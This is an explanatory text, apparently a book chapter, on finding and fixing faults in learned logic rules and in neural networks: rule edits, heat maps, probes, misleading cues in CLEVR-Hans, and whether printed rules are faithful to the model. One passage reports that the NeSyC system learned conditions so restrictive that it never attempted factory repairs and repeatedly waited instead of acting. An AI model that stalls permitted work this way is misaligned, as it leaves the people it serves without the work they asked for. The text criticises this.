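Editing a rule keeps its useful part, as with NESTA's rule for "take". But the system's rule language may not be able to express the right edit. NESTA's language had no negation, and the cliff-walking agent's rule for moving right needed three atoms, but its template allowed only two. If a person can write the corrected rule by hand and the software can run it, such a limit applies only to training.

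The fourth option is to hold the corrected rule fixed and retrain the others. This makes sense when the other rules have adapted to the fault, for example when a rule gained weight only because it compensated for the faulty one. But retraining can change every other weight, so someone has to read the whole program again. If the training data still reward the fault, the fault may return through a different rule. Neither the NESTA paper nor the *Pong* paper reports trying this option, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

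### How a sensible edit can make an agent worse

The block-stacking agent from the previous section shows how far the effects of a small edit can spread. It has no rule for the start because pred3 requires an existing column. It seems natural to drop that requirement:

```
before:  pred3(X) ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)
after:   pred3(X) ← on(X,Y), top(X)
```

After the edit, pred3 is true of any block with nothing on top of it, so the agent can put a single block on any free block. With the published weights, we can calculate the chance that its next move is useful:

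| Arrangement | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Four single blocks | 48% | 75% |
| A column of two and two single blocks | 100% | 33% |
| A column of three and one single block | 73% | 50% |
| Two columns of two | 16% | 16% |

The edit works as intended at the start. But once there is a column, the new rule also supports putting one single block on the other, which creates a second column, and putting a block on itself, which does nothing. The average number of moves rises from 4.6 to 9.5, and the return falls from 0.91 to 0.81.

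Someone who tested only the starting position would accept this edit. A better test compares the old and new rules in every state and lists the states where the action probabilities differ. This is easy with four blocks because there are only 73 possible arrangements. The list would include arrangements where the old rules worked perfectly, and a person could check those first.

In larger worlds, the comparison has to use recorded states, and those recorded under the old rules may not include all the important ones. The block-stacking agent hardly ever built two columns of two before the edit, but afterward at least half of all runs pass through that arrangement, where the agent can only move at random. The new agent therefore also has to be tested in complete runs, repeated enough times to distinguish a real change from luck.

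The other tests to run depend on the fault. If an edit changes an invented predicate, the tests should cover every rule that uses it. If the agent relied on a misleading cue, the tests should include situations where that cue is absent or wrong, such as *Pong* with an invisible opponent.

The tests should also penalise an agent for failing to act. Lee and colleagues evaluated NeSyC, another system that learns rules and checks actions against them, on a benchmark about repairing faulty factories. NeSyC never attempted a repair, so it fixed none of the factories, but it was also the only method that made no unsuccessful repairs. In Mars, it had learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its planning, and it repeatedly waited instead of acting.

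## How errors are analysed in neural networks without rules

In every repair so far, someone could identify a rule, an input or a line of code and change it. A plain neural network, such as the one Jiang and Luo tested, has no such rule. Its behaviour comes from many learned weights, and no single weight corresponds to a condition such as "this light faces my lane".

An analyst can still find out a good deal. The main methods start from different material and answer different questions:

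| Method | Input | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping failures | many test cases, right and wrong | groups of cases with a high error rate | Which cases go wrong together? |
| Attribution | one case and the network's answer | a score for each part of the input | Which parts influenced the answer? |
| Probing | the network's internal activity, with labels for one property | a small classifier and its accuracy | Does this layer contain the property? |
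| Circuit tracing | one case and the network's internal activity | a graph of internal steps | How did the input lead to the answer? |
| Causal intervention | one internal part and a change to it | the new answer | Does the answer depend on this part? |

To see what each contributes, suppose a network controls a car that, like the one in the traffic-light example, sometimes drives off at a red light when a green light for a side road is in view.

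### Which cases fail, and where the network looked

The analyst might begin with 1,000 junctions where the car should stop. A side-road light is visible at 100 of them. The car wrongly goes at 40 junctions, 30 with a side-road light and 10 without. The error rate is 30% with a side-road light and 1.1% without one. The analyst can use this to decide which training data to collect, but side-road lights may be more common at busy junctions, and the traffic may be causing the errors.

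The count also requires someone to have recorded where the side-road lights were. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, review methods that don't need such records. One of them, Spotlight, assumes that similar inputs produce similar activity in a network's last hidden layer, and searches that layer for regions with many errors. It returns a set of cases, and a person has to work out what they have in common.

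Attribution works on a single case. For an image, it usually produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. If the map for the car is brightest over the side-road light, the analyst knows the car reacted to the wrong object.

A heat map is less useful when the network relies on the wrong property of the right object. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. The network classified every training image correctly, but only 23% of test images in which the colours no longer matched the digits. It classified one zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the nines in the training images. The heat map highlighted the zero itself, as it would for a sound classifier. Because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, a heat map cannot show which of them the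 network used.

Attribution can also score named inputs, such as red and ahead. A common method, Integrated Gradients, raises all the inputs gradually from a baseline, often 0, to their actual values. It then computes:

```
score of an input = (its value − its baseline) × average slope of the output

with respect to that input
```

Suppose the output is red × ahead and both inputs are 1. The slope for red at each point is the current value of ahead, which averages 0.5 on the way from 0 to 1, so red scores 0.5. Ahead scores 0.5 for the same reason. If the output is instead the average of the two inputs, both slopes are 0.5 throughout and the scores are the same. Yet the first function supports stopping only when both conditions hold, while the second gives half support to stopping at a red light that faces another road. Different functions can therefore produce identical scores, but a person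 reading the rules would see the difference at once.

Language models add a further difficulty because they write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on earlier ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that existing methods connect each token directly to the prompt and leave out these intermediate steps. Its method gives every token a set of influences that add up to 1, then multiplies the influences along each path and adds up the results.

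For example, a final answer may depend 20% on prompt word A and 80% on an intermediate result, which depends equally on words A and B. Word A then scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and word B scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If only direct influence counted, word B would score 0. Walker and Ewetz report average gains of up to 40% in how faithfully the scores reflect the model's behaviour.

### What a layer contains

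A probe is a simple classifier that an analyst trains to read one property from a layer's activity. For the car, the analyst could label each junction by whether the green light faces the car's lane, then train a probe to predict that label from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new junctions, the network has the information, and the fault probably lies in how the network uses it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing, or the layer may hold it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to read.

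Probes can be misleading about damage to a network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. In one, TabPFNv2, average probe accuracy over 49 datasets rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. When they disabled part of the first block, the accuracy of the probe already trained at layer 9 fell by 37.6 percentage points. A new probe trained on the damaged network still did better than chance, so some of the information had survived, but in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

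Analysts can also train probes to predict the kind of failure and use the prediction to choose a repair. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, before the model writes its answer. If the probes predict a failure caused by a degraded image, a second model restores the image and the first one tries again. A sequence of probes averaged 49.2 out of 100 across four models, on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. A single classifier choosing among all five outcomes scored 41.2. Both scores are low enough that many cases will get the wrong repair.

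### Tracing and changing the internal steps

Probing shows that information is present in a network, but only an intervention can show that the network relies on it. Biloš and colleagues included an intervention in their study of TabPFNv2. At layer 9, the network gives each labelled row an attention weight, which determines how much the row contributes to a prediction. They proposed a simple rule based on an attention-weighted vote among the labelled rows. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's.

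Making all the attention weights at layer 9 equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. If the network follows the rule, flipping the labels of the rows with the most attention should also corrupt the vote, and tests confirmed that it does.

The intervention shows that attention at layer 9 is necessary, but Biloš and colleagues note that other parts of layers 9 to 11 may also contribute, especially when there are many classes. The correlation falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten.

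Researchers draw graphs of a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) found measurable differences between the graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning steps on arithmetic and Boolean problems. In one case, a model misread an arithmetic expression and made a subtraction error, and amplifying a multiplication feature led it to the right answer. The feature can therefore affect this error, but amplifying it might cause errors in other calculations, so the change isn't yet a repair.

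Such a graph can also rule out an obvious explanation for an error, such as a faulty step in the reasoning. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced a model's error on a competition mathematics problem and found that the reasoning in the prompt had hardly any influence. The preference for the wrong token came mostly from built-in biases, above all from the marker at the start of the text, so rewriting the reasoning would probably not have helped. Even the most detailed graphs in the paper leave out very weak links, much as a ∂ILP printout leaves out rules with low weights.

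### A grey cube as a misleading cue

The closest direct comparison between network explanations and symbolic ones is an older experiment by Stammer and colleagues. They created CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The smaller version has three classes:

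| Class | What defines it | Misleading cue in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images contain the same cues as the training images, but in the test images the cube can have any colour and the sphere can be rubber. A model that relies on the cues will therefore do well on the validation images but badly on the test images.

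Stammer and colleagues compared two models. One was an ordinary image network. The other used a perception module, already trained on similar scenes, to list the objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position, and a second network then classified the list. They call this second model neuro-symbolic, but it learned no logic rules, and they explained its decisions by applying Integrated Gradients to the list. The experiment therefore compares pixel-based explanations with symbol-based ones, and it can't show whether learned rules would have done better than either.

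Both models learned the misleading cues. The image network's heat maps were too vague to show which objects mattered. Stammer and colleagues retrained it with a penalty for relying on parts of the image outside the relevant objects, which made the maps much sharper. Test accuracy barely changed, because a map centred on a cube doesn't show whether the network is using its shape or its colour. The symbolic explanation scored each attribute of each object separately, so "grey" appeared as a distinct reason.

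They corrected the second model with a similar penalty, this time for relying on attributes outside the true definition of the class. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Model | Three classes: validation | Three classes: test | Seven classes: validation | Seven classes: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
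| Symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Symbolic model, corrected | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

The two corrections contained different amounts of information. The image network learned which objects mattered, while the symbolic model in effect received the definition of every class. A real user who knew those definitions could have written the classifier directly. Still, the difference follows from the representations, since a mask over an image cannot express "the shape but not the colour".

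A more realistic test used a single global correction, which told the model never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The retrained model classified roughly 229 more images of class 1 correctly, and roughly 194 fewer images of classes 2 and 3. Perhaps it assigned too many doubtful images to class 1, or the penalty disturbed the rest of its training.

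If the model had been a set of rules, the faulty one might have looked like this:

```
class1 ← large(X), cube(X), grey(X), large(Y), cylinder(Y)
```

Deleting grey(X) would not change the rules for the other classes. The wider rule could match images from those classes, but someone could check for that before using it.

### Later results on the same images

Researchers still use CLEVR-Hans to test for misleading cues. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), for example, uses the difference between validation and test accuracy to measure how much a model depends on them.

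The main finding has held up better than the exact figures. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) also found that a neural-symbolic learner did worse on test images than on validation images. But its image network reached only 48.7% accuracy on the three-class version, far below both figures Stammer and colleagues reported for theirs. Splitting the image into objects before classifying it with a plain network raised accuracy only to 53.0%. The experiments must have differed in something important, such as the network or its training.

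Learned rules can avoid the cue. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports high accuracy for NEUMANN, a system that learns logic rules by gradient descent, and attributes this to the system's pre-trained perception module and carefully designed background knowledge. A preference for short rules could help too. If a large cube and a large cylinder never occur together outside class 1, the rule above fits the training images equally well with or without grey(X), and the shorter version is correct. The same preference would favour the wrong rule if the misleading cue were simpler than the true definition, for instance if grey objects appeared only in class 1.

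### Learning rules about a network's failures

Someone who can't read rules inside a network can still learn rules about it. Collevati and colleagues did this for a network that detects vehicles in generated images. They gave a rule learner the images on which the network failed as positive examples and those on which it succeeded as negative examples. The background facts described the vehicles in each image. One of the resulting rules was:

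```
hard(S) ← contains(S,V), utility_bike(V), north(V)
```

A scene is hard for the network if it contains a utility bike facing north. The researchers deliberately created this weakness by making five of the 21 kinds of vehicle extremely rare in training and putting some of these five in different classes from vehicles that looked similar. The network then mistook utility bikes, which counted as urban bicycles, for mountain bikes, which counted as sports bicycles.

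Researchers generated new images to match the rules and trained the network further. The share of urban bicycles it recognised rose from 80% to 94%, then to 98% after a second round of rule learning and training. Longer training on the original images had not removed the problem, so the new images probably caused the improvement.

On real photographs, the same method raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%. Accuracy on the worst class, leisure vehicles, rose from 62.3% to 90.0%, while accuracy on vans fell from 88.0% to 85.8%. Collevati and colleagues used the same validation images to find the weaknesses and to score the repairs, so the improvements may be somewhat overstated. Their results also don't show how well the method finds weaknesses that nobody planted.

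The rules needed interpretation. On the photographs, one learner produced 408 rules for four classes, and the researchers kept only conditions that appeared in at least a third of the rules for a class. A rule for urban bicycles required a utility bike facing southeast and a small metal vehicle in the scene, though the second condition is probably a coincidence. Even a good rule of this type shows where the network fails, but not what happens inside it.

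An older method works in the opposite direction. *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derived rules from the training data and counted how often a network's predictions broke them. One rule gives a range for the proportions of the box around a car, which can flag absurd predictions such as a "car" that stretches across the whole picture. But each range covers only 98% of the training examples, so about one correct box in fifty falls outside it. With up to 300,000 rules, a violation is a reason to check a prediction but does not prove it wrong.

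### Rules that imitate an agent

Surrogate rules go further and try to reproduce a network's decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* applies this idea to neural agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The method records what each agent did in each state, describes the states with predicates that a person has chosen, and searches for the shortest rules that fit. For example:

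```
forward ← ego(n), good_shelf(north,D), D ≤ 1
```

Under this rule, an agent that is carrying nothing goes forward if a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. To measure how well the rules match an agent, the paper defines an activation rate for each action:

```
activation rate = times the agent took the action and the rules supported it
                  / times the agent took the action
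```

During training, the share of the agents' actions that the whole rule set matched rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The rules for loading a shelf matched better than those for movement, perhaps because an agent can turn right in two ways (once to the right or three times to the left) but has only one way to load. Even at the end, the rules failed to account for at least 70% of what the agents did, so someone investigating a particular mistake would usually find no rule for it.

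A high activation rate wouldn't be conclusive either, because the formula ignores false alarms, where the rules recommend an action the agent doesn't take. A rule that recommended going forward in every state would have an activation rate of 100% for that action. The method that learns the rules does take rejected actions into account. It would be useful to also measure how often the agent takes an action when the rules recommend it.

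There is a deeper problem with using surrogate rules to find a fault. Another of the warehouse rules is:

```
forward ← ego(g), agent(east,D), D ≥ 0
```

It applies when the agent is carrying a requested shelf and another robot is somewhere to the east. The network may be responding to the other robot, or other robots may often be to the east when the way to the goal lies ahead but have no effect on its output. The records fit both explanations. To decide between them, someone would have to move the other robot in the simulator and see whether the agent still goes forward.

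A surrogate is a description of the network written afterwards. Unlike a ∂ILP agent, the network never uses the rule, so deleting it would change only the description and wouldn't answer the question. The description also depends on the predicates available. A surrogate learner with predicates only for the ball would probably have produced a rule in which the *Pong* agent followed the ball, when in fact it watched its opponent.

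Biloš and colleagues describe their voting rule as a summary of input and output, "not claims about internal computation". They accept a surrogate as faithful only if it closely matches the network's probabilities, accuracy and individual answers, and still holds after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network named in the rule. This intervention connects the rule to the network's mechanism.

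A surrogate that is good overall can be unreliable in a particular case. The voting rule met the full standard on 40 of 49 datasets, but the paper reports an average accuracy 5.0 points below TabPFNv2's, and the standard allows a gap of only 3. If both figures come from the same runs, the average gap on the other nine datasets must be at least 14 points.

### Two kinds of diagnosis compared

| | Learned rules | Network without rules |
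|---|---|---|
| Location of the fault | a rule, a missing rule or a wrong atom | part of the input, a layer or an internal feature |
| Scope | every state that satisfies the rule's body | the cases tested, and probably similar ones |
| Repair | edit the rule, then test | add data, penalise a cue and retrain, or alter internal activity |
| Predicates | a person supplies most of them before training | the network runs without them, but many explanations require them |
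| Typical tasks | small worlds and games with known objects | photographs, language and large tables |

The biggest practical difference from rule-based analysis is scope. A person can work out from the cliff-walking agent's rule for moving right that the agent will waste moves at the right-hand wall of a grid of any size. A heat map covers one image, so the analyst needs many more to find out how far the same fault extends. Grouping failures covers more cases, but only those in the test set.

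The two kinds of diagnosis can be used together. If a trace through learned rules ends at a false atom such as green(a), the analyst still has to find out why the perception module misread the light. That module is usually a neural network, so the analyst will need heat maps, probes and groups of failed images.

Analysing errors without rules also avoids the hardest requirement of rule learning, which is deciding in advance what the rules can mention. Collevati and colleagues had a language model draft lists of attributes to describe their photographs, then corrected the lists by hand. Their rules still covered only properties such as colour, position and type of vehicle, not relations between objects. If a vehicle's reflection in a window causes an error, no rule over those attributes can express the cause, but a heat map might show it immediately.

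For many tasks, nobody knows how to write an adequate list of rules. A person can recognise a friend's handwriting or a sarcastic reply without being able to explain how, and a network can learn such distinctions from examples. Requiring rules would mean giving up the task or accepting worse results, as with the tumour and diabetes rules that were less accurate than the networks they imitated. A network can still be repaired when the fault inside it is unknown. For example, repairing the vehicle detector did not require finding out which of its weights were wrong.

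## When the printed rules differ from the trained model

Surrogate rules can misdescribe a network because the network never uses them. Learned rules are part of the model, but a printout of them can also misdescribe it, because a model such as ∂ILP computes with all its weighted candidate rules and only a few are printed.

Suppose the self-driving car from the traffic-light example has learned six alternative rules for going:

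```
0.55   go ← green(X), ahead(X)
0.09   go ← green(X), inView(X)
0.09   go ← green(X), near(X)
0.09   go ← green(X), bright(X)
0.09   go ← green(X), high(X)
0.09   go ← green(X), steady(X)
```

With Evans and Grefenstette's threshold of 0.1, only the top rule appears. That rule is good, but the other 45% of the weight is on rules that aren't shown.

The car now comes to a red light in its own lane. A green light for a side road is in view, near, bright, high up and steady. For simplicity, suppose every atom is certain and stop has a valuation of 0.95. The printed rule doesn't apply, but the five unprinted rules do. They are alternatives for the same place in the program, so their weights add up and go gets 0.45. The car therefore goes 0.45 / (0.95 + 0.45) = 32% of the time. Someone who calculated from the printed rules would expect 2.5%, and would find no printed rule that explains the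 difference.

The entropy of these weights, 1.41, suggests that rules are missing but doesn't identify them. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would reveal all six, but that threshold would not help if the same 45% were spread over 45 rules at 0.01 each. A lower threshold can also cause the opposite error by printing rules too weak to produce a conclusion on their own.

### Sound, complete and faithful

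Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, use exact terms for these two errors. They treat the model M and the printed rules R as functions. Each takes a dataset D, which is a set of facts, and returns the facts it predicts:

```
sound:      R(D) ⊆ M(D)   for every dataset D
complete:   M(D) ⊆ R(D)   for every dataset D
faithful:   R(D) = M(D)   for every dataset D
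```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The words "every dataset" make the definitions strict, since rules that agree with the model on all the test data may still disagree with it on a new case.

In their example, Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis. She has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose that the printout contains this rule:

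```
diagnose(X,Y) ← hasSymptom(X,Z), indicativeOf(Z,Y)
```

The rule also implies that Alice has tuberculosis, which the model does not predict, so the rule is unsound. A doctor who read it would blame the model for an error it doesn't make, and might try to fix it. If the printed rules are incomplete, the model can make an error that none of them explains, as it did at the junction.

These definitions suit models that either predict a fact or don't. Applying them to an agent requires first deciding what counts as predicting an action, such as giving it a valuation above some threshold. Wang and colleagues' theorems do not cover ∂ILP, which they name as a model they hope to analyse later.

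"Sound" has another meaning in some of this literature. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) extracts rules at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, then keeps those with high enough precision. Precision here is how often the head is a known fact when the body is satisfied. A rule that passes this test agrees well with the data, but the model may not use it.

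### Models that count

Wang and colleagues studied DRUM, a successor to Neural-LP. Both systems fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that each link two things, such as contact(alice, bob). Neural-LP came first, from Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. It learns chain rules, in which each atom takes up where the previous one stopped:

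```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)
```

The system stores each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every person or thing. An entry is 1 if the fact holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the contact matrix by the diagnose matrix counts the two-step routes between each pair. If Alice has been in contact with three flu patients, the entry for Alice and flu is 3. An ordinary rule requires only one such patient, and ∂ILP behaves similarly within a round because it keeps the maximum over all choices of Z.

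At each step of the chain, the model uses a weighted mix of relations instead of a single one. In its simplest form, a chain's weight is the product of the weights of its relations, and the total for a possible new fact is:

```
score = sum over all chains of (weight of the chain × number of matches)
```

In the form of DRUM that Wang and colleagues analyse, the model predicts the fact if this score is above a threshold β. It can therefore make a prediction from ten matches of one weak chain, or from one match each of ten weak chains. This mixing is deliberate, as Yang and colleagues want a distribution over rules and do not switch to the single most likely relation after training.

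Their printout also doesn't show how strong the rules are. They divide each rule's confidence by the highest confidence for the same relation, so the top rule always shows 1.00, which means only that no other rule scored higher. For the place where someone married, the top rule is that people marry somewhere in the country of their nationality, and the next two rules have confidences of 0.35 and 0.24.

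### A diagnosis that takes two patients

Wang and colleagues give a small DRUM model in which counting matters. The relation contact has a weight of 1 in the first step, diagnose has a weight of 1 in the second, and all other weights are 0. The score for Alice and flu is then the number of flu patients she has had contact with. Because the prediction threshold is 1.5, the model predicts flu only if she has had contact with at least two.

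The chain rule above has a weight of 1. Whether it appears in the printout depends on the extraction threshold, and neither outcome is right:

| Extraction threshold | Printed rules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | none | incomplete: no rule accounts for any diagnosis |
| below 1 | the chain rule | unsound: one patient is enough |

A longer rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a plain rule derives Alice's flu from her contacts with Bob and Carol. If we replace Carol with Bob in all the facts, every atom in the rule's body still holds, because a plain rule can't require two variables to stand for different people. The rule then derives flu from Bob alone, but the model does not. Wang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that some DRUM models have no faithful set of plain rules.

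They also prove that the printed rules are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. A single match with a printed rule then adds enough weight to push the score past β, and because no weight is negative, nothing else in the data can lower the score. With a lower extraction threshold, the guarantee fails for some models.

Requiring the printed rules to be sound left most of the model's predictions without a rule in tests by Wang and colleagues. They set the two thresholds equal, tried four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on 12 datasets, and counted how many of the model's predictions the printed rules could derive. The share never exceeded 6.25%, and it was zero in five of the 48 cases. If the rules cover wrong predictions at about the same rate as the rest, someone investigating a wrong prediction would find a printed rule for it at most once in 16 attempts.

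### Rules that count too

A faithful printout for the flu model needs a rule that can tell two patients apart:

```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,V), contact(X,W), V ≠ W,
                diagnose(V,Y), diagnose(W,Y)
```

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such rules for any DRUM model. For each chain with weight w, it calculates how many matches would be enough without any other chains, which is β / w rounded down, plus 1. Higher counts make no difference. It then checks every combination of counts up to these limits and prints a rule for each combination whose total weight is above β.

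Suppose the flu model also has a second chain, with a weight of 0.6, for symptoms that indicate the disease. Two matches are enough for the contact chain and three for the symptom chain. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, including those with zero matches. Eight of them exceed 1.5, but five of the eight only add conditions to one of these three:

- contact with two flu patients (2.0)
- contact with one flu patient and one symptom of flu (1.6)
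- three symptoms of flu (1.8)

This describes the model completely, and a doctor could dispute each line of it. A reader could get the same information from the plain chain rules and their weights only by knowing about the counting and doing the arithmetic.

The algorithm quickly becomes impractical. With ten relations, each usable in both directions, there are 20 one-step chains and 400 two-step chains. Even if two matches were always enough for the two-step chains, one head relation would have about 10¹⁹⁷ combinations.

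Wang and colleagues' second algorithm is more useful for tracing a particular error. It takes one dataset and builds a rule for each prediction the model makes there, by counting the routes that connect the two things the prediction relates. The rules are sound for every dataset and cover every prediction on this one. Extraction took less than three minutes in all their tests. However, each rule lists every route the algorithm found, including some that contributed little, and they acknowledge that rules with so many atoms may be hard to interpret.

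### Models restricted so that their rules are faithful

One can also change the model before training. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) showed that rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete. They modified the model so that its rules were always faithful, and it still performed comparably on several benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues did the same for DRUM, which consists of several sub-models whose scores it adds together. They tried two restrictions:

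- **SMDRUM** takes the best match in each sub-model instead of counting matches, then adds the sub-models' scores. Its rules can combine one chain from each sub-model.
- **MMDRUM** takes the best match overall. Its faithful printout is simply every chain rule with a weight above β.

If the two chains from the flu example were in separate sub-models, SMDRUM would predict flu only for someone with both a sick contact and a symptom, since 1 + 0.6 is above 1.5. MMDRUM would never predict flu, because neither chain is enough alone. More generally, MMDRUM can't express a rule such as "X is a citizen of Y if X was born in Y and lives in Y".

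The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts that the model finds. These are averages over the four versions of each benchmark, except for Family, which has only one:

| Benchmark | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM | Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| NELL-995 (facts from the web) | 60.6 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
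| WN18RR (word meanings) | 56.7 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| Family (relatives) | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

The effect of readable rules on performance varies greatly between datasets. On Family, MMDRUM does better than DRUM. Its low average on NELL-995 comes from one version, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. Every prediction MMDRUM made there was right, but it found only 19% of the true facts. On the other three versions, the two models are almost level. On WN18RR, MMDRUM is behind in every version, so counting or combining chains seems to be useful for that task.

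Extracting a faithful set of rules from SMDRUM can still take exponential time. On the Family dataset, Wang and colleagues stopped the search after a fixed period. Many of the more complex rules it had found by then were irrelevant in practice, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

### How a false rule gets a high score

A model can also give a high weight to a plainly false rule for reasons that have little to do with the data. *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to how a basic chain model stores its weights. The model has one weight for each relation at each step, but none for whole rules.

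Suppose such a model has to learn two correct rules for grandmother. X is Y's grandmother if X is the mother of Y's parent, or if X is the wife of Y's grandfather. The model needs mother and wife in the first step, and parent and grandfather in the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in each step, it gets four rules:

| First step | Second step | Weight | Who X really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother | parent | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | a grandmother |
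| mother | grandfather | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a great-grandmother |
| wife | parent | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | usually the mother |
| wife | grandfather | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | a grandmother, usually |

Both false rules outrank the second correct one, and an extraction threshold of 0.2 keeps the false rules but drops that correct one. Sadeghian and colleagues prove more generally that if two rules of the same length have no atoms in common, the model must also contain a series of rules that turns one into the other, one atom at a time. Each rule in the series has at least the lower of the two weights. The second-ranked rule must therefore share an atom with the top one.

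Neural-LP has this limitation for rules of the maximum length. On the Family data, its top rule for son, that a son's brother is also a son, is correct. The second rule, that a brother is a son, is false but shares the atom "brother" with the first. Two of the top three rules for son are wrong, as are two of the top three for wife.

Cleaning the training data won't remove such a rule, because the fault lies in the architecture. The printout is accurate, since the model does use the false rule. DRUM fixes this with separate sub-models, so one can hold "mother, parent" and another "wife, grandfather" without mixing them. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that with enough sub-models, suitable weights exist for any set of rules, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training finds them.

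To see whether the rules improved, they asked two computer science students to read the ranked lists for three relations and stop at the first rule that seemed wrong. The students did not know which system had produced which list. The table shows how many correct rules came before the first error:

| Relation | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

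The study is small, with only three relations and two readers, and its measure ignores everything after the first error. The measure also tests the rules against the readers' knowledge of families rather than against the model, so a system that used false rules but printed only true ones would get an excellent result.

The published rules show another way for a printout to go wrong. One of DRUM's top rules is:

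```
son(C,A) ← brother(A,B), mother(C,B)
```

If A is B's brother and C is B's mother, then A is C's son. The head should therefore be son(A,C), at least if son means the same here as in Neural-LP's correct rule. Several other two-step rules in DRUM's list also make sense only with the head reversed. The mistake is probably in the step that converts weights into text, so retraining the model is unlikely to fix it.

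### No best way to extract a rule

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) allows rules to contain branches and loops, not just chains, with a slot for a predicate between every pair of variables. It also avoids adding up routes by keeping a value between 0 and 1 for each thing a variable could stand for and taking the lowest value when several conditions apply.

Each slot still holds a weighted mix of predicates, so someone has to choose what to print. One option is to print the predicate with the highest weight. Another is to print the leading predicates until their weights reach a set total, and join them with "or". Johnson and colleagues tested several methods and found that none worked best for all rules. For their main results they used the second method with a total of 0.25. One of the rules it produced was:

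```
niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)
```

The middle condition allows Y to be an aunt, but the last one requires Y to be a brother, so the rule can never apply to an aunt. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between two rules, one for aunts and one for uncles.

The "or" also shows that the printed rule omits more than half of the slot's weight. The method would have stopped at the first predicate if its weight were 0.25 or more, so "aunt" and "uncle" must each have less than 0.25. The remaining weight must belong to predicates that don't appear. The printed rule therefore isn't enough to conclude that the trained model never recognises an aunt's niece.

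They also measured how much performance the extraction loses. The figures are the share of questions for which the correct answer came first, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Trained model | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Kinships (an Australian kinship system) | 73.5% | 61.7% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 87.8% | 71.2% |

As Johnson and colleagues note, the rules retain much of the model's performance. But a gap of 12 to 25 points means that the rules and the model often give different answers. This matters for diagnosis because an error in one may not occur in the other.

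### Testing a suspect rule against the model

When translating a whole network into rules isn't feasible, a person can still test a single rule. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) applies such a test to graph neural networks, which contain no rules and update the numbers attached to each thing by combining those of its neighbours. The test builds the smallest dataset in which the rule's body holds, runs the network on it, and checks whether the network predicts the rule's head. If different variables in the rule can stand for the same thing, those cases need testing too.

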